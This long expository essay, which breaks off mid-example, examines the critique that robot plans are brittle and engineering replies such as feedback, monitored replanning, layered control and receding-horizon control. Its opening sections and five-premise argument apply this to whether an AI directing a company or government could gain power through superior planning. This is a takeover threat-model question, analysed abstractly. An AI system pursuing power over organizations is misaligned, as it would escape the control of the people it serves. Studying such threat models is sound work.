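# Replanning and layered control as a reply to the charge that plans are brittle

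## The brittleness critique and the reply to it

In artificial intelligence, planning means deciding on a course of action before taking it. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, defines it as "choosing and organizing the actions that can achieve a given objective". A planning program, or planner, needs a model of the world to predict the effect of each action. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is the goal.

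In the mid-1980s, some robotics researchers concluded that machines built around planning programs coped badly with real surroundings. They argued that acting on plans made in advance fails in a changing, poorly modelled world, which is known as the brittleness critique. Defenders of planning usually reply that the problem is carrying out plans without feedback, and that a machine avoids it if it keeps observing and replanning. People have since made a similar argument about AI systems that might try to gain power over companies or governments through superior strategy.

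### Sense, plan, act

The design that the critics attacked goes back to Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s. Shakey perceived its world, planned how to achieve a goal and acted to carry out the plan (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). It was a battery-powered wheeled vehicle with a television camera and a push bar, connected by radio to a mainframe computer. It was given tasks such as "push the box to the next room".

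*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a planning program that held a list of logical statements about the rooms, doors and boxes. For each action available to the robot, the program also held a description of which statements must be true before the action, which ones the action makes false, and which ones it makes true. To go into the next room, for instance, the robot needs an open door between the rooms. The program used these descriptions to compute the situation each action should produce, so it could chain actions together until the goal statement would be true.

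By the 1980s this had become a standard scheme, sense-plan-act. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a chapter written at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the late 1990s, gives the clearest account. A sensing system turns raw sonar or camera data into a world model. A planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries it out. Information flows only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Executing a plan is like running a computer program, and researchers found it dull because whatever intelligence the robot had was in the planner. According to Gat, research until about 1985 focused almost exclusively on planning and world modelling.

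### How plans fail

Gat gives two reasons why these robots performed poorly. Planning takes time, and the world may change in the meantime in a way that invalidates the plan. Once execution has started, an unexpected outcome at one step can cause later steps to run in the wrong context.

A plan can fail because conditions change while someone is making it or carrying it out. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) uses the example of a traveller going from Trento, in northern Italy, to Canberra by way of Sydney. Suppose the traveller spends an evening comparing routes and fares and chooses the best combination at midnight. If the last seat on one of the flights sold at ten, the plan is already useless. Or suppose the bookings go through, but a problem in Hong Kong delays the arrival in Sydney until after the last connection to Canberra. Most people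 would look for a hotel or a morning bus. A traveller who followed the plan without checking whether each step had worked would go to the gate for the missed flight, then take a taxi from Sydney airport and ask for a street in Canberra.

Roboticists were so familiar with this second kind of failure that they had a joking name for it, "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop when it takes a wrong turn.

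Gat explains both mechanisms in terms of the information a robot stores. A world model is stored information about the present, and a plan is stored information about the future. Even a marker for the next step carries the expectation that the earlier steps worked. The robot gets into trouble when its stored information no longer matches the world. One remedy is to store as little as possible. Rodney Brooks of MIT took this approach, under the slogan "the world is its own best model", as part of a wider case against symbolic planning, which he sets out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). The other remedy is to keep the information and update it often.

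Faster computers have not made replanning or layered control obsolete. The neural networks that now control robot arms are large and slow, and a cup can keep tipping while one of them computes its next movements. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a seven-billion-parameter model that took 321 milliseconds to respond even after being optimized for speed. Another model in the paper's comparison is meant to issue a command every 20 milliseconds. Software agents built on language models more often run into trouble because a call to another program fails or returns something unexpected. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to such systems, warns that information from an early step can invalidate the logic of later ones.

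Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, add a third cause to Gat's two: the plan may have been wrong from the start. This is a bigger problem with language models than it was with Shakey's planner, which proved that each plan would work if its model of the world was correct.

### Open loops, closed loops and horizons

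The vocabulary for the dispute comes from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots. In open-loop execution, an agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions without using what it observes along the way, whereas in closed-loop control it chooses each action based on its latest observations.

A textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, shows how much the difference can matter with the cruise control of a car. On a level road each degree of throttle adds 10 mph. Each 1% of uphill gradient takes off 5 mph. Write r for the speed that the driver wants, y for the actual speed, u for the throttle angle in degrees and w for the gradient in percent. The car then obeys

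y = 10(u − 0.5w).

An open-loop controller sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, u = r/10, which gives y = r − 5w. With r at 65 mph the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% slope, an error of 7.69%. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Substituting this into the equation for the car gives

y = (100r − 5w)/101.

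The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, or 0.0769%. On the flat, the car settles at 64.4 mph, a little below the set speed, but a designer can correct this by raising the setting slightly.

The equations also apply when the designer's model of the car is wrong. If a worn engine delivers 9 mph per degree of throttle where the designer assumed 10, the open-loop car does 58.5 mph on a level road and the closed-loop car does 64.3. The closed-loop controller contains no information about the hill or the engine, but it corrects for both because both affect the speedometer reading. Feedback is therefore directly relevant to the complaint that the world is changing and poorly modelled.

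Simple feedback of this sort also has a weakness, which the same chapter compares to driving in thick fog. The driver reacts to the road directly in front of the car and cannot prepare for the bend. Preparing for it requires a planner, and how far ahead the planner looks when it compares courses of action is called its horizon. Horizons in current robotics are often short. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network that predicts 50 movements at a time for a robot that carries out 50 a second, so its horizon is one second.

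Replanning means computing a new plan from the current situation while the old one is still in progress. How far a planner looks ahead and how often it replans are separate choices. The traveller to Canberra can plan three days ahead and still check the departure board every hour.

Between one plan and the next, though, the agent may be acting without new observations. Many of today's robots predict a "chunk" of movements from a single observation and then execute part of it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts the usual chunk at half a second to two seconds, and notes that if something knocks the arm mid-chunk, the motors just hold the commanded positions, whether or not that is sensible. Nearly every planning system is open-loop for some period, and how much this matters depends on how long the period is compared with how quickly things go wrong.

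### The reply in five premises

A related doubt applies to AI systems that would pursue large aims through companies or governments. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with an AI chief executive competing against a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. They argue that the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-range strategy to give the AI much advantage. If they are right, better planning would add little to such a system's power, much as it did little to make the robots of the early 1980s more competent.

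Planning researchers answered the robot version of this critique long ago. In the 2014 paper that uses the traveller example, Ghallab and colleagues write that an agent will execute a finished plan open-loop "only in exceptional circumstances", and will otherwise monitor, extend and repair its plans as it acts. They were partly criticizing their own field, which in their view had produced many planners but very few systems that could act. Extending their answer from robots to an AI at the head of an organization requires five premises, the last two of which have no counterpart in the robot debate.

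1. **The documented failures come from executing plans without feedback.** If planning itself were at fault, planning more often would only produce more bad plans. Some evidence for the premise is older than the critique. The program that Fikes described in 1971 checked the state of the world before every step, skipped steps that had become unnecessary, repeated steps that had failed and called the planner again when nothing in the old plan applied. In his worked example the robot has to fetch a box from another room, finds a door closed that its model listed as open, and gets a new route through two other doors. This was a scenario on paper and not the record of a run. It does show that planning and open-loop execution were separable from early on, even if much of the field then neglected the difference.

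2. **Frequent replanning removes those failures and keeps the benefit of looking ahead.** *AEROS* (2026) reports a direct comparison on a robot task in which one operation, an alignment, failed 30% of the time. A robot that planned once and executed every step succeeded in 70 of 100 trials. When the planner ran again after each step, the robot succeeded in all 100, at the cost of five planner calls in place of one and 0.7 extra steps on average. The 70% is about what the failure rate alone would predict, so the experiment mostly shows that a robot which notices a slip can try again. Wang and colleagues found gains even where nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it. Across 12 combinations of task and language model, a planner that could replan after a failed action got all the objects into place more often than a one-shot planner in every case, although only 7 of the 12 differences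 were statistically significant.

3. **Where planning is too slow, faster layers can cover the gap.** The idea is to put quick, simple controllers beneath the planner, as the three-layer robot designs of the 1990s did, so that something sensible happens while the planner is still computing. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) offers a current test in simulation, with a slow planner above a fast movement network. The robot completed 43.9% of its tasks while working from plans that were typically almost 10 seconds old. It completed 47.2% when it stopped and waited for each new plan, and since the simulated world stopped too, nothing could go out of date in the meantime. Stale plans therefore cost about three percentage points. That is a modest loss, on tasks where the robot failed more often than not under either arrangement.

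4. **An organization can supply such layers to an AI that directs it.** A company already has people and software that answer customers, fix breakdowns and reorder stock without asking the chief executive. The premise is that these could do for an AI director what fast controllers do for a robot's planner. Robot experiments cannot settle this, because a motor controller has no interests of its own and does not misunderstand its instructions, and employees may do both.

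5. **Feedback reaches that AI soon enough, given how fast its situation changes.** The quantity at issue is feedback delay, the time between a change in the world, or an action, and the moment the decision-maker can observe it and respond effectively. Speed of thought does little to shorten it. Gat points out that "fast" and "slow" have meaning for a robot only in relation to the rate at which its environment changes, and the same holds for a firm. An AI that can revise its strategy in a minute is still steering by old news if the results of a product launch take a year to arrive and competitors change their prices every month.

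## Does the critique apply to planning itself or to execution without feedback?

The first premise of the reply is that plans are brittle because they are executed without feedback. Whether this is fair depends on which objection the critics raised. One objection is that plans become outdated as the world changes, which feedback addresses. Another is that the model behind the plan is wrong, or divides up the world in a way that does not suit the task. Feedback addresses this only if the error shows up in what the machine observes and the machine has some way to correct it. The most radical objection is that a plan is only a description, useful to someone who designs or watches the robot, and plays no role inside it. Feedback does not answer this objection.

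### Stale plans and Shakey's monitor

Planning researchers knew that plans could go stale long before the critics wrote. Munson (1971) argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot must monitor the success of its plan if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Shakey had such a monitor, a program called PLANEX, which Fikes described the same year. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how it worked.

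Shakey's developers first considered making a whole new plan after every step, but rejected this as "too costly". In their timings, the robot's planner, STRIPS, took 2 minutes 5 seconds to find a four-step plan and 12 minutes 26 seconds to find a seven-step one.

PLANEX was therefore designed to reuse as much of its existing plan as possible. It stored the plan in a triangle table, with a row and a column for each action. Each column lists the statements that its action makes true and, further down, which of these remain true after each later action. An extra column on the left holds the facts about the starting situation that the plan depends on. For any step, the program could read from the table everything that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes and colleagues call this set of statements a kernel.

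Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards:

| Kernel | What must be true | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The box is in room 1 | Stops |
| Step 2 | The robot and the box are in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Pushes the box through the door |
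| Step 1 | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door connects the rooms | Goes through the door |
| No kernel is true | | Calls the planner |

After every action, the program looks for the first true kernel in this order, so it can skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat those that have failed. It takes each action because the conditions for it hold, whatever the action's place in the original sequence.

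The 1972 paper also reports a run with the physical robot, Shakey. It was going through a second room to a third when it found a box blocking the door. The stored plan had variables in place of particular doors and rooms, so PLANEX could fill them in differently, and it sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

Shakey, the robot that came to represent sense-plan-act, was not open-loop. Even Brooks acknowledges in *New Approaches to Robotics* that its elementary actions ran in "fairly tight feedback loops" with its simpler sensors, such as the bump bar.

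Robots in this tradition got their reputation for brittleness partly because they were slow. Brooks reports that a single pass through sensing, modelling, planning and acting took one to five minutes or more, too slow to be of much use in a corridor with people walking about. The monitoring also had gaps. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, write that the planner assumed only the robot's own planned actions would change anything, and that PLANEX did not allow for faulty sensor readings. Sacerdoti (1980), in *Plan Generation and Execution For Robotics*, still listed "dynamic plan repair" among the problems that needed more research.

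Philip Agre and David Chapman, two of the MIT critics, thought replanning after failures was a poor remedy. In *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) they compare it to steering a car only once it has hit something. Their example is a person going into the kitchen to fetch a pen. A robot that replans only when a step fails would replan at a closed kitchen door, but it would go straight past a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, because the pen doesn't stop any step from going ahead. PLANEX could take advantage of luck only when it made a later kernel true, and it did not look for better plans.

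This complaint is fair against an agent that waits for failures, but much weaker against one that replans all the time, since a new plan made outside the kitchen could start from the pen on the desk. Fikes and Nilsson accept in retrospect that a new plan might have been more efficient than the old one. They explain that PLANEX kept to the old plan because they assumed replanning took a lot of computation.

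### Wrong models

A new plan is only as good as the description of the situation from which the planner starts. In the scenario that Fikes worked through in 1971, besides the closed door, the robot's model puts one box in the wrong place and omits another. The robot bumps into the omitted box, backs off, takes a picture of it, adds it to the model and finds a way round. When it arrives where the other box should be and feels no contact, it takes another picture and corrects the position. This is a favourable case because both errors lead to observations that contradict the model, and the corrections concern boxes and positions, which the program could already describe.

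Errors about the effects of actions were harder to correct. Fikes and colleagues imagine an action that consistently fails to produce one of its listed effects. The system should then delete that effect from its description of the action, restrict the conditions under which it expects the effect, or change the action itself. They "offer no algorithms" for making these changes. Under the procedure they describe, PLANEX could find the same kernel true after every attempt and keep trying the same action, because it can observe the failure but cannot learn from it.

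A robot can't detect some errors because its model has no terms for them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks describes an old AI puzzle about monkeys, boxes and bananas. Programs for the puzzle describe the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, which doesn't help determine whether the bananas are rotten. A robot with this model could fetch a rotten banana, check the outcome against every statement in the model and record a success.

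Work on monitoring mostly did not address this problem. SIPE, the system in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984), could monitor a plan and replan, but Wilkins assumed that new information would arrive as predicates, statements already in the planner's terms. Agre and Chapman raise a related difficulty about names. If a plan calls for putting block A on block B, something has to determine which objects in the room are A and B. That would be easy if every object had a bar code, but identifying luggage at an airport or cars in a car park often takes work.

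Shakey escaped much of this because its builders arranged the rooms to suit the model. According to Brooks, the walls were a uniform colour with dark baseboards, which made the edge of the floor easy to find, and the faces of each block were different colours. He says that twenty years later no mobile robot had matched all aspects of Shakey's performance in a more general setting such as an office.

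Brooks's remedy was to give up the central model and use the world instead. He argues that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, and the robot just has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". Advocates of feedback should find this appealing, but it relies heavily on the sensors. Gat points out that a sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall, so that the wall seems to vanish. Sensing more often does not help if every reading is wrong. A robot with no memory may drive into the wall, whereas one that remembers it from a moment ago can conclude that it is probably still there.

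Brooks's position on this was less absolute than his slogan. In the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, Jordanous (2020) quotes a later paper in which Brooks allows "partial models of the world" but still rejects explicit goals. Toto, one of his later robots, built maps. PLANEX's kernels were also partial models, since they included only what mattered to the rest of the plan. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) concludes that Brooks's systems contained as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and that Brooks's real objection was to central control. If Müller is right, better feedback does not settle the dispute, because it does not remove central control.

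### Plans as descriptions

In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (Brooks, 1987), an internal MIT working paper, Brooks replies to Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had asked whether it was time to work on monitoring plans during execution. McDermott gave the possible answers religious names. A theist thinks the subject is important and ready for study, an agnostic wants to wait for better sensors, and an atheist thinks the whole idea of executing and maintaining a plan is misguided. Brooks declared himself an atheist, so he was rejecting monitored plans as well as unmonitored ones. This makes it hard to read his critique as an attack on open-loop execution alone.

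He thinks plans help designers and observers but "provide nothing to a robot operationally". In a fable he uses to illustrate this, some neuroscientists receive a computer and know that running a program on it involves compiling, linking and loading. They probe the circuits for the part that does each job and find what looks like noise, because the hardware is not organized that way. People who watch intelligent behaviour from outside may be making a similar mistake when they divide it into planning and executing.

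Brooks also argued that the level at which planning stops is arbitrary. A planner may issue the step "move from A to B". On a real robot, another planner may then have to find a path across the floor, and some robots have a third for accelerating the motors. Eventually a program acts without further planning, and engineers had been finding ways to introduce such programs earlier in this chain. Early robot arms followed a list of positions. To put a peg into a hole, a newer kind of arm holds the peg at a tilt and presses with a suitable force, so that it slides along the surface until its corner drops into the hole. No program has to compute exactly where the arm will be. Marc Raibert's hopping machines likewise regulated their hopping height, forward speed and body attitude without planning where to put each foot. Brooks saw no reason to limit this approach to the lower levels, and expected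 that robots would eventually need no planner.

These are good examples, but they come from the bottom of the hierarchy, where the physics of the situation can produce much of the behavior. Even there, Brooks says that a "planner" (the quotation marks are his) has to arrange things so that pushing leads to the hole, so somebody has looked ahead, even if it was the programmer. The objection also seems wrong about machines that do contain planners. When PLANEX filled in the variables of its plan differently, Shakey went through a different door, so the stored plan was part of the cause of what the robot did. Brooks proposed to settle the matter by building both kinds of robot and seeing which worked better, but that would test their performance without showing that plans do nothing in the robots that have them.

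Other critics kept plans but gave them a smaller role. Agre, writing alone, treats the structure of behaviour as emerging from interaction with the environment, but adds that people regularly make and use plans in the ordinary sense of the word. He and Chapman dispute the sense-plan-act view that using a plan is like running a computer program. They think it is more like following directions. For example, three people who did not know the area found their way from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away with a single sentence of instructions. The sentence left out the lack of a sign for Essex Street near the crossing, the fence that made a short detour necessary, and the driveway that could be mistaken for the "first right", so the walkers worked these things out when they got there.

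Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reaches a similar view from anthropology. The work opens by contrasting European navigators, who chart a course and try to stay on it, with navigators from Truk in the Pacific, who set off towards a destination and steer by the wind, waves and stars. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is essentially of the Trukese kind. Plans are vague in advance because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and in later accounts they make the action look more orderly than it was. People use plans as one resource among others. Suchman studied users of a large photocopier whose computerized help system treated their actions as reflecting underlying plans, and found that the system was fundamentally limited by its insensitivity to users' actual circumstances.

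If this is right, checking whether each step succeeded is not enough, because the executor also needs the judgement to work out on the spot what a step means. The plan may still be useful. Agre and Chapman had written a program, Pengi, that played a video game without any plans. It could kick one ice cube against another to line it up for a shot at an enemy bee, because it recognized layouts that indicate what will happen next. Its makers had supplied this kind of foresight, and Pengi regularly did "silly things" in situations they had not yet wired it for. They say that many other activities do require plans.

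### Replies to Brooks

In a later exchange, Chapman wrote that plans are "not necessary—or necessarily useful—in activity", which leaves room for them to be useful sometimes. Gat argues that researchers were wrong to assume for years that planning was sufficient for intelligent behaviour, but that their mistake "clearly does not justify the conclusion that planning is therefore unnecessary". Gat suspects that both the planning researchers and their critics were hoping to find a single elegant mechanism at the root of intelligence.

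Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that perception picks out the properties that matter for the task. But Kirsh argues that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. If that is right, the hopping machines are a real success, but we can learn little from them about tasks such as choosing a route to Canberra.

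Brooks had warned that simulations tempt researchers to assume away the problem of perception, and he wanted theories of intelligence tested on real robots in real surroundings. Etzioni (1993) replies in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheaper. A software robot for the UNIX operating system, then under development at the University of Washington, led its builders to work on planning with incomplete information and on interleaving planning with execution. So planning remained useful outside simulation when combined with feedback. An operating system is an easier environment, though, because it reports its state in symbols that a program can use directly, so the difficulty about rotten bananas hardly arises.

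Etzioni also questioned Brooks's argument from evolution. Brooks noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, which he took to suggest that sensing and moving are the hard part and that reasoning is "rather simple" once they are in place. Jordanous reports Etzioni's objection that evolution may stand still for long periods and then move quickly, so the time an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to its difficulty.

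### How much of the first premise survives

The premise holds for stale plans, but late feedback was to blame as well as missing feedback. Shakey had feedback in 1972, and later robots in the same tradition were still too slow for a busy room. The evidence is also weaker than the word "documented" suggests. Brooks remarks that robotics and AI in those years proceeded by demonstrations, with few explicit experiments and no controls, so nobody can say what share of the failures faster replanning would have prevented.

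Replanning would not have prevented all of these failures. A robot whose model cannot represent what is going wrong will start from the same mistaken description each time it replans. The premise that replanning corrects failures is safe only for agents that can notice their errors and revise their models. The reply to the brittleness critique needs only machines in which plans partly guide action, such as Shakey. It does not have to refute the theory that people and animals act without executing plans.

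## Receding-horizon control: planning far, committing briefly

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is a standard engineering method for replanning often while still looking ahead. A controller plans over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first step or first few steps, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The theory of this method shows when the reply's second premise, about the benefits of frequent replanning, is true.

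### How errors build up between corrections

Suppose an agent wants to keep a quantity x at zero. At each step it can add any amount u, but random noise w also pushes x up or down:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

For example, x could be a boat's distance from its course in metres, with one gust of wind per step. The gusts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

If the boat starts on course, the best plan made in advance is to do nothing, because each gust is as likely to push one way as the other. The variances of independent gusts add, so after 25 steps the variance of the error is 25 and its standard deviation is 5. An agent that observes x at every step can set u(t) = −x(t) to cancel the accumulated error. Only the effect of the latest gust then remains, so the standard deviation stays at 1 however long the voyage lasts. If the agent corrects every five steps, five gusts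 accumulate and the standard deviation reaches √5, about 2.2, just before each correction.

The expected squared error, averaged over the 25 steps, is 13 for the open-loop plan, 3 with a correction every five steps and 1 with a correction at every step. Correcting every five steps therefore achieves most of the possible reduction. Correcting at every step still leaves an error of 1 because the agent cannot cancel a gust before it arrives.

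The example favors feedback, because the agent sees x immediately and can undo any error in one step without penalty. It also involves no real planning, since the rule u = −x is as simple as a thermostat's. Planning starts to matter when actions carry a penalty or are limited, or when their effects are delayed.

### The algorithm

A receding-horizon controller repeats the following loop:

1. Estimate the current state from the latest measurements.
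2. Find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost from that state.
3. Apply the first action only.
4. Shift the remaining actions forward by one place, as a starting point for the next search.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the boat is 5 metres off course. The controller plans two steps ahead and minimizes the sum of the squared steering actions and the squared distances from the course. Its best plan is −3 followed by −1, which should take the boat from 5 to 2 and then to 1. The controller applies the −3, but a gust leaves the boat at 3 instead of 2. The best two-step plan from 3 begins with −1.8, so the controller applies that instead of the planned −1.

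Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (2013) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Propoi. Other researchers reinvented it several times in the 1960s, but computers were too slow for it to have much impact. In the 1970s engineers began to use it successfully in chemical plants, where conditions change slowly enough for a computer to keep up.

In Grüne's formulation, step 2 of the loop means choosing u(0), …, u(N−1) to minimize

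ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to

- x(0) = the current state
- x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), for j = 0, …, N−1
- u(j) in U and x(j) in X, for j = 0, …, N−1
- x(N) in X₀.

The model f predicts the next state from the present state and action. The stage cost ℓ is the penalty for each step, such as the distance from a target plus the effort used. U contains the possible actions, and X contains the allowed states. The terminal cost F depends on the state in which the plan ends, and the terminal set X₀ contains the states in which it may end.

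The ability to handle constraints is a large part of the method's appeal, because a planner can slow down before it reaches a limit. But a planner with a short horizon can reach a position from which no allowed plan exists. For example, if a car has to stay clear of a wall and plans only one second ahead, every plan may satisfy the constraint until the car is too close to stop.

The terminal set prevents this if, from every state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it. For the car, the set could be all states in which the car is standing still. If the car has an allowed plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then stand still for one more step. Grüne calls this property recursive feasibility.

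### What the terminal cost does

A controller can replan at every step, find the optimal plan each time and still never reach its target. One example is the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), which moves away from zero without control, with a stage cost of x² + u² and no noise. The table shows what a receding-horizon controller does from any state x.

| Horizon N | Terminal cost | First action of the best plan | Next state |
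|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 2x |
| 2 | none | −x | x |
| 3 | none | −1.5x | 0.5x |
| 1 | 5x² | −1.67x | 0.33x |

With a one-step horizon and no terminal cost, the action changes only its own term in the sum, so the optimal action is to do nothing, and x doubles at every step. With a two-step horizon, the controller holds x where it is forever. With a three-step horizon, it brings x towards zero. A one-step horizon with a suitable terminal cost does better still.

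What makes a terminal cost suitable is a condition that links it to the stage cost. From every state x in the terminal set there must be an action u that keeps the system in the set and satisfies

F(f(x, u)) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, u).

The terminal cost F must fall by at least the step cost. In the last row of the table, the action lowers F from 5x² to about 0.56x², a drop of about 4.44x², which exceeds the step cost of 3.78x².

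The proof that this produces stability uses the shifted plan, which consists of the old plan without the action just applied, plus one final action of the kind that the condition guarantees. The added action's cost is at most the reduction it makes in the terminal cost. The shifted plan's total cost is therefore lower than the old plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken, and the new optimal plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. So the optimal cost falls at every step by at least that step's cost. Since it can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, and the system must approach its target. Control theorists call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function. Grüne credits a survey by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert (2000), *Constrained Model Predictive Control*, as probably the first to set out the conditions for this proof systematically.

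A designer can also omit the terminal cost and use a longer horizon, as in the third row of the table. Grüne gives conditions under which some finite horizon is long enough. With either approach, performance approaches that of an ideal infinite-horizon controller as N grows. These results are for "nominal" control, which assumes the model's errors are too small to matter. The brittleness critique was about poorly modelled worlds, so the stability proof alone does not answer it.

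For hard problems, nobody can write down a good terminal cost by hand. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, compares receding-horizon control with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searches many moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with a neural network, which serves as the terminal cost. The trained network can also suggest moves instantly, but these are too inaccurate to play directly. According to Bertsekas, the prevailing view is that long lookahead contributed most to the success of such programs, and the trained evaluator probably less. The parallel is imperfect because AlphaZero plans against an opponent, which the controller of a chemical plant doesn't have.

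Terminal costs can also come from a simple policy that already works. The controller estimates the cost of following that policy from the end of the plan and uses this as F. Bertsekas calls the method rollout and describes it as simple and very reliable. It can require a lot of simulation, because the number of estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps in the lookahead.

### Replanning often is no substitute for looking far ahead

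Suppose an investment costs 3 now and pays 5 four steps later. A planner with a three-step horizon and no terminal value calculates a total of −3 for investing and 0 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. It makes the same comparison at every later step and turns down a profit of 2 each time. Replanning more often would not change this, even with a perfect model, and feedback does not help because no observation contradicts the plan.

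One fix is to extend the horizon to four steps. The other is to give the planner a terminal value, an estimate of what its position is worth when the plan ends. If the planner assigns a value of 4 to an investment that is one step from paying out, investing scores −3 + 4 = 1, so the planner invests. But if the estimate is too high, the planner makes bad investments. A planner that values such investments at 8 will pay 7 for a return of 5 every time it plans.

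The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) point out that only the differences between the estimates for the states the agent could reach matter. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent makes the same choices as it would with perfect estimates. The notes also cite an example of Bertsekas's in which a longer horizon makes a controller perform worse.

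Hovd (2004) stresses in *A brief introduction to Model Predictive Control* that the controller has to solve its optimization problem in the short time between measurements. Replanning more often leaves less time for each search, so the controller may have to shorten its horizon. The second premise therefore holds only for an agent that can see far enough ahead, or judge positions well enough, to notice the benefit. This matters most for long-range strategy, where much of the benefit lies beyond any horizon the agent can search.

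### Sequences and policies

Even with a long horizon, a replanned sequence of actions is more limited than a full closed-loop policy, because it fixes each future action in advance instead of making it depend on the state the agent then observes. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, describes a sequence as a "degenerate" policy, one whose actions don't depend on the state. Ordinary receding-horizon control optimizes over sequences. It is closed-loop in execution, because the controller starts each plan from a new observation. But it is open-loop within each plan, which is why the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as "open loop planning".

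Whether a planner compares action sequences or policies can change its first action. Suppose an agent can take a safe prize of 6, or walk to a fork where one of two doors hides a prize of 10 and a sign shows which one. A planner that compares sequences has to choose the door in advance. With an even chance of choosing correctly, it values the walk at 5 and takes the 6. A planner that compares policies can consider "walk to the fork, read the sign, open that door", which is worth 10. Replanning at the fork would have helped the first agent, but it never got there because it took the safe prize.

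In the example, replanning did only as well as an open-loop plan. Bertsekas proved that one form of replanning, open-loop feedback control, never has a higher expected total cost than the best sequence of actions chosen at the start. At every step, this controller uses everything it has observed so far to work out the probabilities of the possible states, then finds the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task. The rest of the old plan is always still available, and the controller departs from it only when new information makes another sequence look at least as good. If the probabilities are right, these changes cannot raise the expected cost.

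The lecture notes that state this result give it little weight. Open-loop control often performs very badly when there are disturbances, so a guarantee of doing no worse isn't worth much. The result also depends on correct probabilities and on averaging over all possible disturbances, which takes a lot of computation.

Many practical controllers use a shortcut called certainty equivalence. They replace each uncertain quantity with a single typical value, plan as if that value were certain, and replan at every step. This is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and, according to the notes, often performs well elsewhere. But it can do strictly worse than a good plan carried out without replanning. Suppose a tunnel usually takes 10 minutes but takes 200 on one day in ten, while the main road always takes 20. A driver who plans with the typical value takes the tunnel and needs 29 minutes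 on average. A driver who plans at home with the full probabilities, and never replans, takes the main road and needs 20. Replanning doesn't help the first driver because there is no way out of the tunnel once inside.

*On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) gives a more encouraging result for small disturbances. It analyzes controllers that ignore noise when planning but replan from the current state at each step, with a horizon that shrinks as the task nears its end. The gap between the resulting policy and the true optimum is of order ε⁴, where ε measures the size of the noise, so halving small noise should cut the gap by a factor of about 16. Ignoring noise when planning therefore loses very little if the noise is small, but the tunnel's rare, very long delays do not meet that condition.

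### Actions taken to learn

The agent at the fork could have got its information without taking an extra action. More often, an agent has to take an action mainly for what it reveals. A planner that optimizes a fixed sequence gives the action no credit for this, because no later action can depend on what the agent finds out.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call a controller "feedback" if it uses only past measurements and "closed-loop" if it also allows for the measurements it will make later. In more common usage both are closed-loop. A controller that anticipates its measurements has to balance caution and probing. A strong action whose effect is uncertain increases the uncertainty about where the system will end up, which is a reason for caution, but it also shows more clearly what the action does, which is a reason to probe.

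Their numerical example has only two steps. A quantity starts at zero and, without intervention, drifts up to about 3.5 after one step and about 6 after two. The controller's task is to keep it near zero using a lever of unknown strength. In one of the seven cases they simulated, the best estimate of that strength is zero, so even the direction in which the lever pushes is unknown. Pulling the lever in the first step then has some cost and no expected benefit in that step. Four of the controllers they compared left it alone, including one that solved the open-loop problem again at each step. That controller learned nothing from the first step, so it left the lever alone in the second step too. Its average cost was 24.10.

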